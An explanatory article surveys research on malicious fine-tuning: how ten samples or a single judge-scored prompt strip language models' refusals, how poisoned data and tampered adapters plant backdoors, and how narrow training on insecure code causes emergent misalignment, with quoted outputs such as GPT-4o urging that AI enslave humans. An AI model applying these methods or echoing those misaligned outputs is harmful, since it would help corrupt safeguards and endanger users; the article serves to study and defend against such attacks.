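# Malicious fine-tuning: how a few samples can corrupt a pre-trained network, and what protects against it

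## What does it mean to corrupt a pre-trained network with a few samples?

Malicious fine-tuning is the further training of an existing neural network to make it serve harmful ends. It is possible because developers train large networks on broad data that other people can then adapt to their own purposes with a little extra training. An attacker can do the same, with hardly more data than an honest user needs. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten samples, at a cost of under $0.20, and got it to respond to nearly any harmful request.

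### Pre-training, transfer learning and fine-tuning

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training determines the values of a network's weights. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the network learns from a vast dataset that mostly needs no human labels. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Pre-training gives the network general knowledge of patterns and features that may be useful in many later tasks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST.

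Transfer learning reuses what a pre-trained network has learned to help with a new task. A network trained on millions of everyday photographs can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so it may need only a few hundred X-rays to learn to sort them, far fewer than a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning is a common way to do this. The user continues training the pre-trained network on a smaller dataset, which shifts the weights somewhat but preserves most of what the network has learned.

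For a language model, each sample consists of standing instructions $s_i$ (the "system prompt"), a user's request $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the trainer wants. Qi and colleagues write the task of fine-tuning on $m$ such samples as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the initial weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. The formula selects the change that makes the target answers most probable, given the instructions and requests that go with them. The logarithm makes improbable answers count heavily. A target answer to which the model already assigns a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds about 6.9, so training pushes the model hardest where its current behaviour is furthest from the samples. In practice, the computer solves the problem in steps.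 At each step, it takes a small batch of samples, works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the sum, and makes a small adjustment. A dataset of 100 samples in batches of ten gives ten steps for every pass through the data.

The formula contains no term for what the answers are about. The same arithmetic that makes the model a better customer agent when the answers are polite replies to customers also makes instructions for fraud more probable when the answers contain them.

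Changing all the weights of a very large model takes a lot of expensive hardware, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes much of that cost. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, a layer with input $x$ produces

$$y = \theta_0 x + \theta_B \theta_A x$$

where $\theta_0$ is the frozen matrix, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $\theta_A$ has only $r$ rows and $\theta_B$ only $r$ columns, and $r$ is much smaller than $k$ or $d$. Take a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$ the two added matrices hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so that at the first step the model behaves exactly as before, and after training the user can add the product $\theta_B\theta_A$ into the original weights, at no extra cost when the model runs.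 On GPT-3, according to *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, it cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed on graphics processors to a third, with results as good as those of full fine-tuning or better on the models tested. The added matrices, which practitioners call an adapter, also make a small file that people can share without the model itself.

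### Safety training

Pre-training only rewards a model for predicting text correctly, so a newly pre-trained model may continue a recipe for poison as fluently as a recipe for soup. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe the usual sequence. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on answers that people have written or picked as ideal. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. This last part is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

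Safety training is further training of the same weights, and nothing locks them afterwards. Qi and colleagues point out that developers designed it to restrain a finished model while people use it, not to withstand another round of fine-tuning by somebody else. For years, developers mostly tested whether a model refused harmful requests, rather than whether it would still refuse after more fine-tuning.

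### Integrity, and whose intentions count

Computer security has long divided harm to a system into three kinds. FIPS 199, a US federal standard whose definitions Clayton State University reproduces, defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorized modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as a disruption of access to it. For an AI system, integrity means roughly that the system does what its owner intends. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the attacker wants.

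An attacker who coaxes customers' records out of a bank's chatbot breaches its confidentiality, and one who floods it with requests until it stops responding attacks its availability. An attacker who retrains it to steer savers towards a fraudulent fund breaks its integrity. An attack on integrity can also make a breach of confidentiality easier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work in which malicious samples in the training data made it much easier to find out afterwards whether a given person's record had been in that data.

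The definition doesn't fit one common case well. A person who downloads a model and trains away its refusals owns the copy, and the copy does what its owner wants. Vassilev and colleagues put this under a fourth heading, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. It still counts as corruption in the broad sense if the developer who added the refusals is also an owner whose intentions matter. But the difference has practical consequences, because a bank that has received a corrupted chatbot wants to find and fix the fault, while a person who corrupted a model on purpose does not.

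Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish two forms of corruption in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, and one attack can cause both. A model may lose its safe behaviour in general, which any tester with a list of harmful requests will notice. Or it may contain a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a language or a longer text pattern. On all other inputs, a backdoored model can look normal.

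### Four positions from which to attack

How much an attacker can do depends on what they can access. Li and colleagues sort attackers into four categories by that access.

| Position | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Downloader of open weights | All the weights, and everything that happens inside the model as it runs | The weights, the samples, the training method and any filter around the model |
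| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The model's answers, never its weights | The samples, and the few settings the company offers |
| Contributor of poisoned samples | His own samples, and often little else | A part of the data on which someone else will train |
| Supplier of a tampered model | All the weights before delivery, but not necessarily what the recipient does later | The weights, or an adapter, before delivery |

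People who download a model's weights have the most freedom to change it. The makers of Dolphin, for example, fine-tuned the open-weight model Mixtral 8×7B to remove its safety training. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) used Dolphin in their experiments for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* because it often gave good answers to harmful requests. A developer has to build any protection into the weights before releasing them, because it cannot enforce safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *TamperBench*, a test suite for open-weight models, that this is because people redistribute and adapt such models without oversight.

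An attacker using a fine-tuning service has to go through the company that runs it. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on it in private, and the customer uses the result over the internet without holding its weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, and the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. The company can inspect the samples, fix the training method and test the model before giving access, none of which is possible when the attacker downloads the model. In May 2026 OpenAI notified developers of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning. According to an email quoted in a post on its forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Tessl, a software company, reported that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude could still be fine-tuned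 through managed services on cloud platforms after the announcement.

The other two positions need no access to the training run. Poisoning works through data that someone else collects. Vassilev and colleagues describe how this can happen with web data. A dataset's publisher may supply only a list of web addresses. If an attacker buys some of the listed domains after their owners let them expire, anyone who later downloads the dataset receives the attacker's pages. Smaller datasets are exposed too, since many organizations gather instruction samples from crowdworkers or open contributions, which Li and colleagues note are hard to vet. The poisoner usually cannot tell how much other data will dilute his own, or what settings the victim will use for training.

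The supplier of a tampered model is in the opposite position. He has complete control of the weights until he releases them, but cannot see what happens to them afterward. He might upload an adapter with a hidden backdoor to a public sharing site, describe it as an improvement for some ordinary task, and wait for others to download it and merge it into their models. The recipient may then fine-tune the model on his own clean data, but Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived that.

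The attackers therefore also differ in how much they have to hide. The downloader can corrupt a model crudely, because only he has to be satisfied with it. A customer must get past the company's checks. Poisoners and suppliers have to leave a model that its new owner will willingly use, which is why backdoors matter most for them.

### Measuring the damage

Measuring whether a model has become harmful requires a list of harmful requests, a judge and a scale. Much of the early research used the harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues gathered 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request, the model's answer and a marking guide, and had it grade each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that receive a 5. Before any attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending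 on the system prompt, so a difference of a few points between two experiments may mean little.

Souly and colleagues built a finer measure, the StrongREJECT score, out of dissatisfaction with the way researchers were counting successes. Many papers on jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training without touching its weights, counted any answer that was not a refusal. One such paper reported a success rate of 43% against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own score for a single answer is

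$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A language model judges each answer. It sets "refused" to 1 or 0 and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does gibberish. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625. A model's score is its average over the test requests, and the full set has 313 requests.

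The judge's scores are close to those of human raters. On 1,361 answers that people had also scored, the judge was off by 0.077 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases was off by 0.58 and nearly always too high. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A high score therefore shows that a model will help and that its help is coherent, but not that it can provide dangerous information that a search engine can't.

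Harmfulness rates and StrongREJECT scores cannot be converted into each other. A model that gives a mediocre answer to every harmful request could have a harmfulness rate of zero and a StrongREJECT score of 0.5. Both measures also need a baseline. Hossain and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with weak refusals, scored 0.64 before anyone had tampered with it.

Anyone testing an altered model must also check that it is still capable, because training only for harmful answers can ruin its other abilities. Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, the highest StrongREJECT score, ignoring all else. With those settings, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. The StrongREJECT judge is supposed to mark down useless answers, and to some extent it does, but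 an answer can be specific and convincing and still be wrong. A model this damaged would be little help with anything difficult, so counting it as a full success for the attacker would overstate the danger.

Hossain and colleagues therefore accept an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy by no more than a tenth of its original value. For Qwen3-8B, this means accuracy must stay above about 53%. One exam is a narrow check on a general-purpose model, but MMLU-Pro tracks their other tests fairly well. When MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by a tenth or more, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases.

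## How few malicious samples are enough?

In 2023 three research groups showed that a little fine-tuning could make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. One group used 340 samples, another 100, and the third as few as ten. In February 2026 researchers at Microsoft did it with one sample, using a different kind of training. Making a model behave badly towards people who ask for nothing harmful has mostly taken thousands of samples.

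### From 340 samples to ten

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to attack GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained the model on 340 harmful requests with answers and tested it on 59 others. One team member graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Before the attack, GPT-4 complied with four of the 59 requests (6.8%), some of which were arguably harmless, such as a request for tax advice. Afterwards, it complied with 56 (94.9%). The researchers estimated the total cost at under $245. More than half of that paid people to write the requests, and training cost about $63.

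They could have used far fewer samples. When they trained GPT-4 on a random tenth of the set, about 30 samples, it still gave harmful answers to nearly all the test requests, though more of those answers included words of discouragement. The full attack also did little damage to the model's ability. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight open-weight chat models from five organizations on 100 samples each, which took an hour on one graphics processor. They tested each model on 200 harmful questions. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and after the training every model answered at least 98%. Meta had used about 100,000 samples in the safety training of its Llama-2 models, 1,000 times as many as the attack used.

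The same researchers also varied the number of samples used to train the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2. Fifty samples had nearly the full effect, with the model answering 93.0% of the questions, compared with 99.5% after 100 samples and all of them after 500 or 2,000. Two people graded the answers it gave after training on 100 samples and rated 76% extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful, so the model was usually providing harmful content, not just failing to refuse. Its average score on six tests of general ability slipped from 55.8 to 55.1.

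Qi and colleagues used even fewer samples. They drew 10, 50 or 100 from a public collection of harmful conversations, made sure none overlapped with their test requests, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest Llama-2 chat model on them for five passes. The harmfulness rates were as follows.

| Model | Before | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
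| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten samples worked about as well as a hundred. The dip at 50 is a difference of six answers out of 330 and is probably noise. Ten samples affected Llama-2 a little less. Half its answers got the worst grade, a 5, and the other half averaged about 2.2, so most of those were probably still refusals or close to it. But for Llama-2, ten samples made up a single batch, so the whole attack took only five steps. Qi and colleagues did not try fewer than ten samples.

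All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, tried a similar attack on six more recent open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion weights, mixing 100 malicious samples into 4,900 harmless ones. On the StrongREJECT requests, the refusal rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 99.4% to 24.6%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 98.4% to 24.9%. Other models changed less. A reasoning model that DeepSeek had built on Qwen2.5-14B went from 39.3% to 28.8%, but it refused far fewer requests to begin with, so its rate had less room to fall.

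Halloran also found a loss of ability, which the earlier studies had not. Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 13.4% on average. Llama-3.1-8B's score for following instructions dropped from 79.9 to 30.9, and the share of summaries with factual errors rose by 41 percentage points on average across the six models. On a test of how well a model helps with cyberattacks, three of the six did worse after the attack. An attacker would have had a more obliging but less competent assistant. It is hard to say how much of the decline the malicious samples caused, because the 4,900 harmless ones were text from books, and five passes of training on them could by itself make a model worse at conversation.

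### One request and a judge

In the experiments above, the attacker supplied harmful answers and trained the model to copy them. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead used a dataset of one unlabelled prompt, meaning a request with no example of how the model should respond.

This works because the training relies on rewards. Copying makes a finished answer more probable, whereas reward-based training starts from the request alone. The model writes several answers of its own, a second model acts as judge and scores them, and the next step makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The method that Russinovich and colleagues adapted, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others in its group:

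$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose four answers score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3, so the fourth answer gets a value of about +1.7 and the other three get negative values. The step then raises the probability of the fourth answer. The model writes a new group of answers, which score slightly higher on average, and the process repeats. A further term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which helps preserve its other abilities.

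Developers commonly use this method to make models more helpful and better behaved, according to Microsoft's blog post about the research. Russinovich and colleagues instead had the judge score answers that carried out the harmful request above refusals. The request was comparatively mild, asking for a piece of fake news without mentioning violence, crime or sex.

They tried this on 15 open-weight models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Google's Gemma and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They multiplied the share of harmful requests that each model answered by the share of its general ability that it kept, so that an attack that ruined the model would score low. The average score was 79% after training on one request and 81% after training on a much larger set. Two older methods, which remove refusals by editing the model directly, averaged 69% and 58%. The largest of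 the 15 models has 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, so the experiment doesn't provide direct evidence about the biggest models.

Going from ten samples to one is a smaller step than it sounds, because the single-sample attack also relies on a judge. A model trained to copy ten written answers learns only from those answers, whereas a model trained on one request with a judge writes many answers and gets some information about what the attacker wants from each score. Most of the teaching therefore comes from the judge, which in this case was GPT-4.1, a far more capable model than some of those under attack. The attacker doesn't have to collect harmful answers but must pay for more computing and for the judge. The attacker also needs control over the training method, which customers of a service that accepts only written answers don't have.

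Russinovich and colleagues then applied the method to an image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe pictures. They used 200 requests for sexual images, and a separate model judged how harmful each picture was. On new requests of the same kind, the share of harmful pictures rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Ten requests had a "qualitatively similar" effect, while another reward-based method produced only a modest increase with the same ten. This is weaker evidence than the results for text, since the generator already produced harmful pictures more than half the time.

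Microsoft cautions in its post against overinterpreting these results. Safety training reduces harmful output in many real deployments, and the experiments test how much of that effect remains after someone trains the model further.

### Spread to other kinds of harm

The results above suggest that an attacker does not need samples for every kind of harm he has in mind. Yang and colleagues left three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) out of the training data and took all 200 test questions from those three, so the rates of 98% and more are for kinds of harm that the samples did not cover.

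The samples were also all in English, and each had only one question and one answer. When Yang and colleagues translated the test questions, the larger Llama-2 model answered 98.5% of the Chinese versions and 92.5% of the French ones, up from less than 20% in either language before the attack. An attacker evidently does not need to undo safety training separately in each language. In longer conversations, 28 of 30 exchanges that had begun with a harmful answer continued with another.

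Russinovich and colleagues give the most detailed results, using SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests in 44 categories. The original GPT-OSS-20B answered 13% of the requests, and none in 25 of the categories. After training on the one request about fake news, it answered 93% overall and at least 60% in every category, including terrorism, violent crime and fraud.

The spread has limits, though. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder and more dangerous requests, unlike those in their training data, and the fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten of them. It refused the other six when asked directly and answered them only in longer conversations, where the original GPT-4 still refused. The effect spread less in the image generator than in the language models. Training on sexual images made it only somewhat more likely to produce violent or disturbing ones, and not consistently. Russinovich and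 colleagues suggest that safety training mostly keeps a language model from using knowledge it already has, whereas an image generator may never have learned to draw some of the things that its safety training covers.

### Emergent misalignment

A model without refusals is dangerous when someone asks it for something dangerous, but fine-tuning can also make a model harmful to people who ask innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Every answer in the data was code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

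The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. They included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of their husband consider hiring a hitman. On a set of eight questions, it gave answers of this sort 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which narrow training on bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

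Training on insecure code does a different kind of damage from removing refusals. Betley and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models mostly refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. The models trained to comply mostly accepted harmful requests and answered innocent ones without malice. A tester who uses only harmful requests could therefore pass a model that gives ordinary users dangerous advice.

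Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code alone does not cause the problem. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned in this way when the user in each sample had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. So it matters whether the answers in the samples deceive the user.

The sample counts are much higher here. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 samples of code and, in another experiment, 14,927 lists of numbers. The numbers came from a model told to be evil, and included many with unpleasant associations, such as 666. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the code experiment with 5,400 samples on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the other 12, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became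 misaligned in both training runs. Three more did so in one of the two runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training, which gives a rough idea of how many samples it takes to cause misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 was no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code until after step 8 of about 40. By then it had gone through some 1,000 samples and learned at least 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. In the other runs that ended in misalignment, the difference appeared between steps 12 and 36, or after roughly 1,500 to 4,600 samples. These figures are for one pass through the data, and a smaller set might have the same effect over several passes.

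Schreiber and Goldstein conclude from this that the problem comes from training for too long, and that developers can often avoid it by stopping early. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping before it did would have kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues doubt this, because when they followed the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder through training, its coding skill kept improving after misalignment appeared. Stopping early would have sacrificed some of that skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and left the model better behaved in general. The dispute matters more to an honest company with flawed data than to an attacker, who has no reason to stop early.

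The kind of data can matter more than the amount. According to figures from Chua and colleagues (2025), cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but was misaligned at a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models were trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, 90% of their misaligned answers were not about sport. Harmless data can also dilute the effect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which at least 75% of the samples had to contain insecure code before the wider misalignment appeared. If that holds generally, an attacker who controls only a small part of a dataset will find it hard to cause emergent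 misalignment, even if they can easily weaken the model's refusals.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that handles both pictures and text, on 1,500 samples in which a photograph of a face came with a question and a racist answer. They then asked it about everyday photographs unrelated to the training data. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on these photographs, but reached only 41.2 on questions without pictures. With a smaller LoRA adapter, the average was 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 without, so a text-only safety test would have missed nearly all the damage.

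Gulati and Raval also report that the score reached 39.12 when 10% of the samples were harmful, which would be about 150 samples. That would be a remarkably low count for emergent misalignment, but the score needs checking because it and its margin of error are identical to those they report for the smaller adapter trained entirely on harmful data. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely.

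The measured rates also depend heavily on how misalignment is tested. The 20% for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that a rate can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, or when the threshold for calling an answer misaligned changes. They built a larger test, with 3,202 items, that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Using it on eight open-weight models and 13 harmful datasets, they found that two models with nearly the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways.

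### What harmless fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary public datasets, for a single pass. Alpaca, which consists of tens of thousands of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly, and from 0% to 18.8% after a dataset of questions about pictures.

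So a customer who only wants a more useful assistant can lose a good part of the model's refusals without noticing. In the attack studies, the malicious content of the samples may therefore not have caused all of the rise in harmful answers. Still, malicious samples are almost certainly far more potent. Ten of them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to 88.8%, while the whole Alpaca dataset raised it to about a third of that.

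The accidental damage to safety was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these areas less thoroughly, but they could not rule out the pre-training data as the cause. Larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. More passes through the data did not always make it worse, possibly because a model trained too long on one dataset also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

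Careful training may avoid most of the problem. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues made a harmless version with the same requests but good answers. They trained the models on these versions in exactly the same way, and misaligned behaviour hardly increased on a test that included requests for dangerous content. Their settings were gentler than those of some earlier studies, and the harmless versions, unlike Alpaca, contained good answers to the same requests that had bad answers in the harmful data.

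### Why the counts do not line up

The drop from 340 samples to one across these studies isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because the researchers attacked different models and defined success differently.

| Study | Malicious samples | Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 340 | 59 requests | A person finds the answer useful for the harmful purpose, even if it includes discouragement |
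| Yang and colleagues | 100 | 200 questions | The model answers instead of refusing, according to fixed rules and then a human check |
| Qi and colleagues | 10, 50 or 100 | 330 requests | GPT-4 gives the answer the worst of five grades |
| Halloran | 100 among 5,000 | StrongREJECT requests | The refusal rate falls |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 1 request without an answer | Five public test sets | The judge that belongs to each test set finds the answer harmful |

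Zhan and colleagues would count an answer that helps but advises against the plan as a success, while Qi and colleagues might well give it a 4, which would not count. The 94.9% for GPT-4 and the 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore do not show that the stronger model was easier to corrupt.

The results for GPT-OSS-20B show that measured harm can depend heavily on the test. After training on one request, the model answered 93% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and 96% of those in HarmBench, another public set. The same model scored 46% on StrongREJECT, which also grades whether an answer is specific and convincing. The choice of test also affects whether one request seems to be enough. Compared with training on the larger set, training on one request scored slightly higher on SORRY-Bench (93% against 91%) but clearly lower on StrongREJECT (46% against 61%).

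The number of samples is also a poor measure of the amount of training. Yang and colleagues trained their larger models on the same 100 samples 15 times and their smaller ones 25 times, which makes 1,500 or 2,500 training examples, counting repeats. The ten-sample attack by Qi and colleagues used 50. With 100 samples, Qi and colleagues found that the number of passes made little difference. But an attacker who halves the samples and doubles the passes still does the same amount of training, so the attack is not obviously any easier.

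Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the model, judge and test stay the same. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found that going from 50 samples to 100 added little for the models of 2023. There is less evidence for newer models, and most studies still choose their own tests. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to reduce this problem by running the same attacks on many models.

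## Why do so few samples suffice?

Attackers undid most of Llama-2's safety training with a thousandth as many samples as Meta had used for it. This makes sense if the attackers had much less to teach. Pre-training has already given the model most of the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, and safety training seems to hold that knowledge back with a small change that is much the same for every harmful request. Good evidence supports both claims. Researchers agree less about how further training reverses the change, especially when the new data is harmless, and two papers from 2026 give different accounts.

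### Knowledge from pre-training

Pre-trained models can give harmful answers without being fine-tuned to do so. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, put 330 harmful requests to the pre-trained versions of two open-weight models. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the safety-trained versions. An attacker who fine-tunes a safety-trained version therefore only has to bring it back to roughly where it started. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise note that attackers' fine-tuning often removes refusals without adding new harmful ability.

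Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide a further test, because they damaged models on purpose and then tried to bring the harmful behaviour back. They gave every weight $w$ a score:

$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}, \qquad L = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

A negative score means that setting the weight to zero would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed at most about 0.001% of all weights, or some 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and kept most of their other abilities. Training them on a few harmful samples restored most of the harmful behaviour. A few samples could hardly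 have taught the models all the knowledge this behaviour requires, so much of it must still have been in the remaining weights.

The recovery was incomplete, however. Some of the retrained models produced text that was structured like harmful instructions but contained nothing usable. Evidently, a few samples can restore a model's compliance with harmful requests faster than its ability to fulfill them. A few samples also can't teach a model chemistry that it didn't learn in pre-training, so this explanation covers only harms that rely on knowledge the model already has.

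A 2024 survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describes malicious fine-tuning as "forgetting" of safety training and "revitalization" of harmful knowledge. In its experiments, fine-tuning on harmful data made the model fit its safety-training data worse and harmful answers better.

### Safety in the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a harmful answer to request $x$ with first token $h_1$ and remainder $h_{>1}$,

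$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose it lowers the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The model then gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries, but anything that restores the first factor to 0.9 brings the rate back to 72%.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training had done roughly this to Llama-2 and Gemma. Each safety-trained model began about 96% of its answers to harmful requests with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made the pre-trained versions, which had no safety training, begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". That alone cut Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%, because text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give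 instructions. When the safety-trained and pre-trained versions processed harmful answers, their predictions differed a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write sample refusals don't start them halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would lead to a penalty.

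<br>

The same pattern helps explain why malicious fine-tuning works so quickly. A model that refuses harmful requests assigns very low probability to the first tokens of a compliant answer, and training produces the largest updates for improbable tokens. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful samples, the first few tokens had the largest errors and produced the largest updates, and their probabilities changed the most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

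To test whether the early tokens mattered, the researchers changed the training method to protect them. They multiplied each token's contribution to the update by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model. When a token has become ten times as probable, the factor is about 0.02 for the second to fifth tokens, but still 0.89 for tokens after the fifth. With this protection, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after the same attack, instead of 88.9%, and Gemma 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Both models could still learn ordinary tasks, although Llama-2 reached 37.4% accuracy in school mathematics, compared with 41.7% under normal training. This is strong evidence that in these two models the attack worked mainly through the opening tokens.

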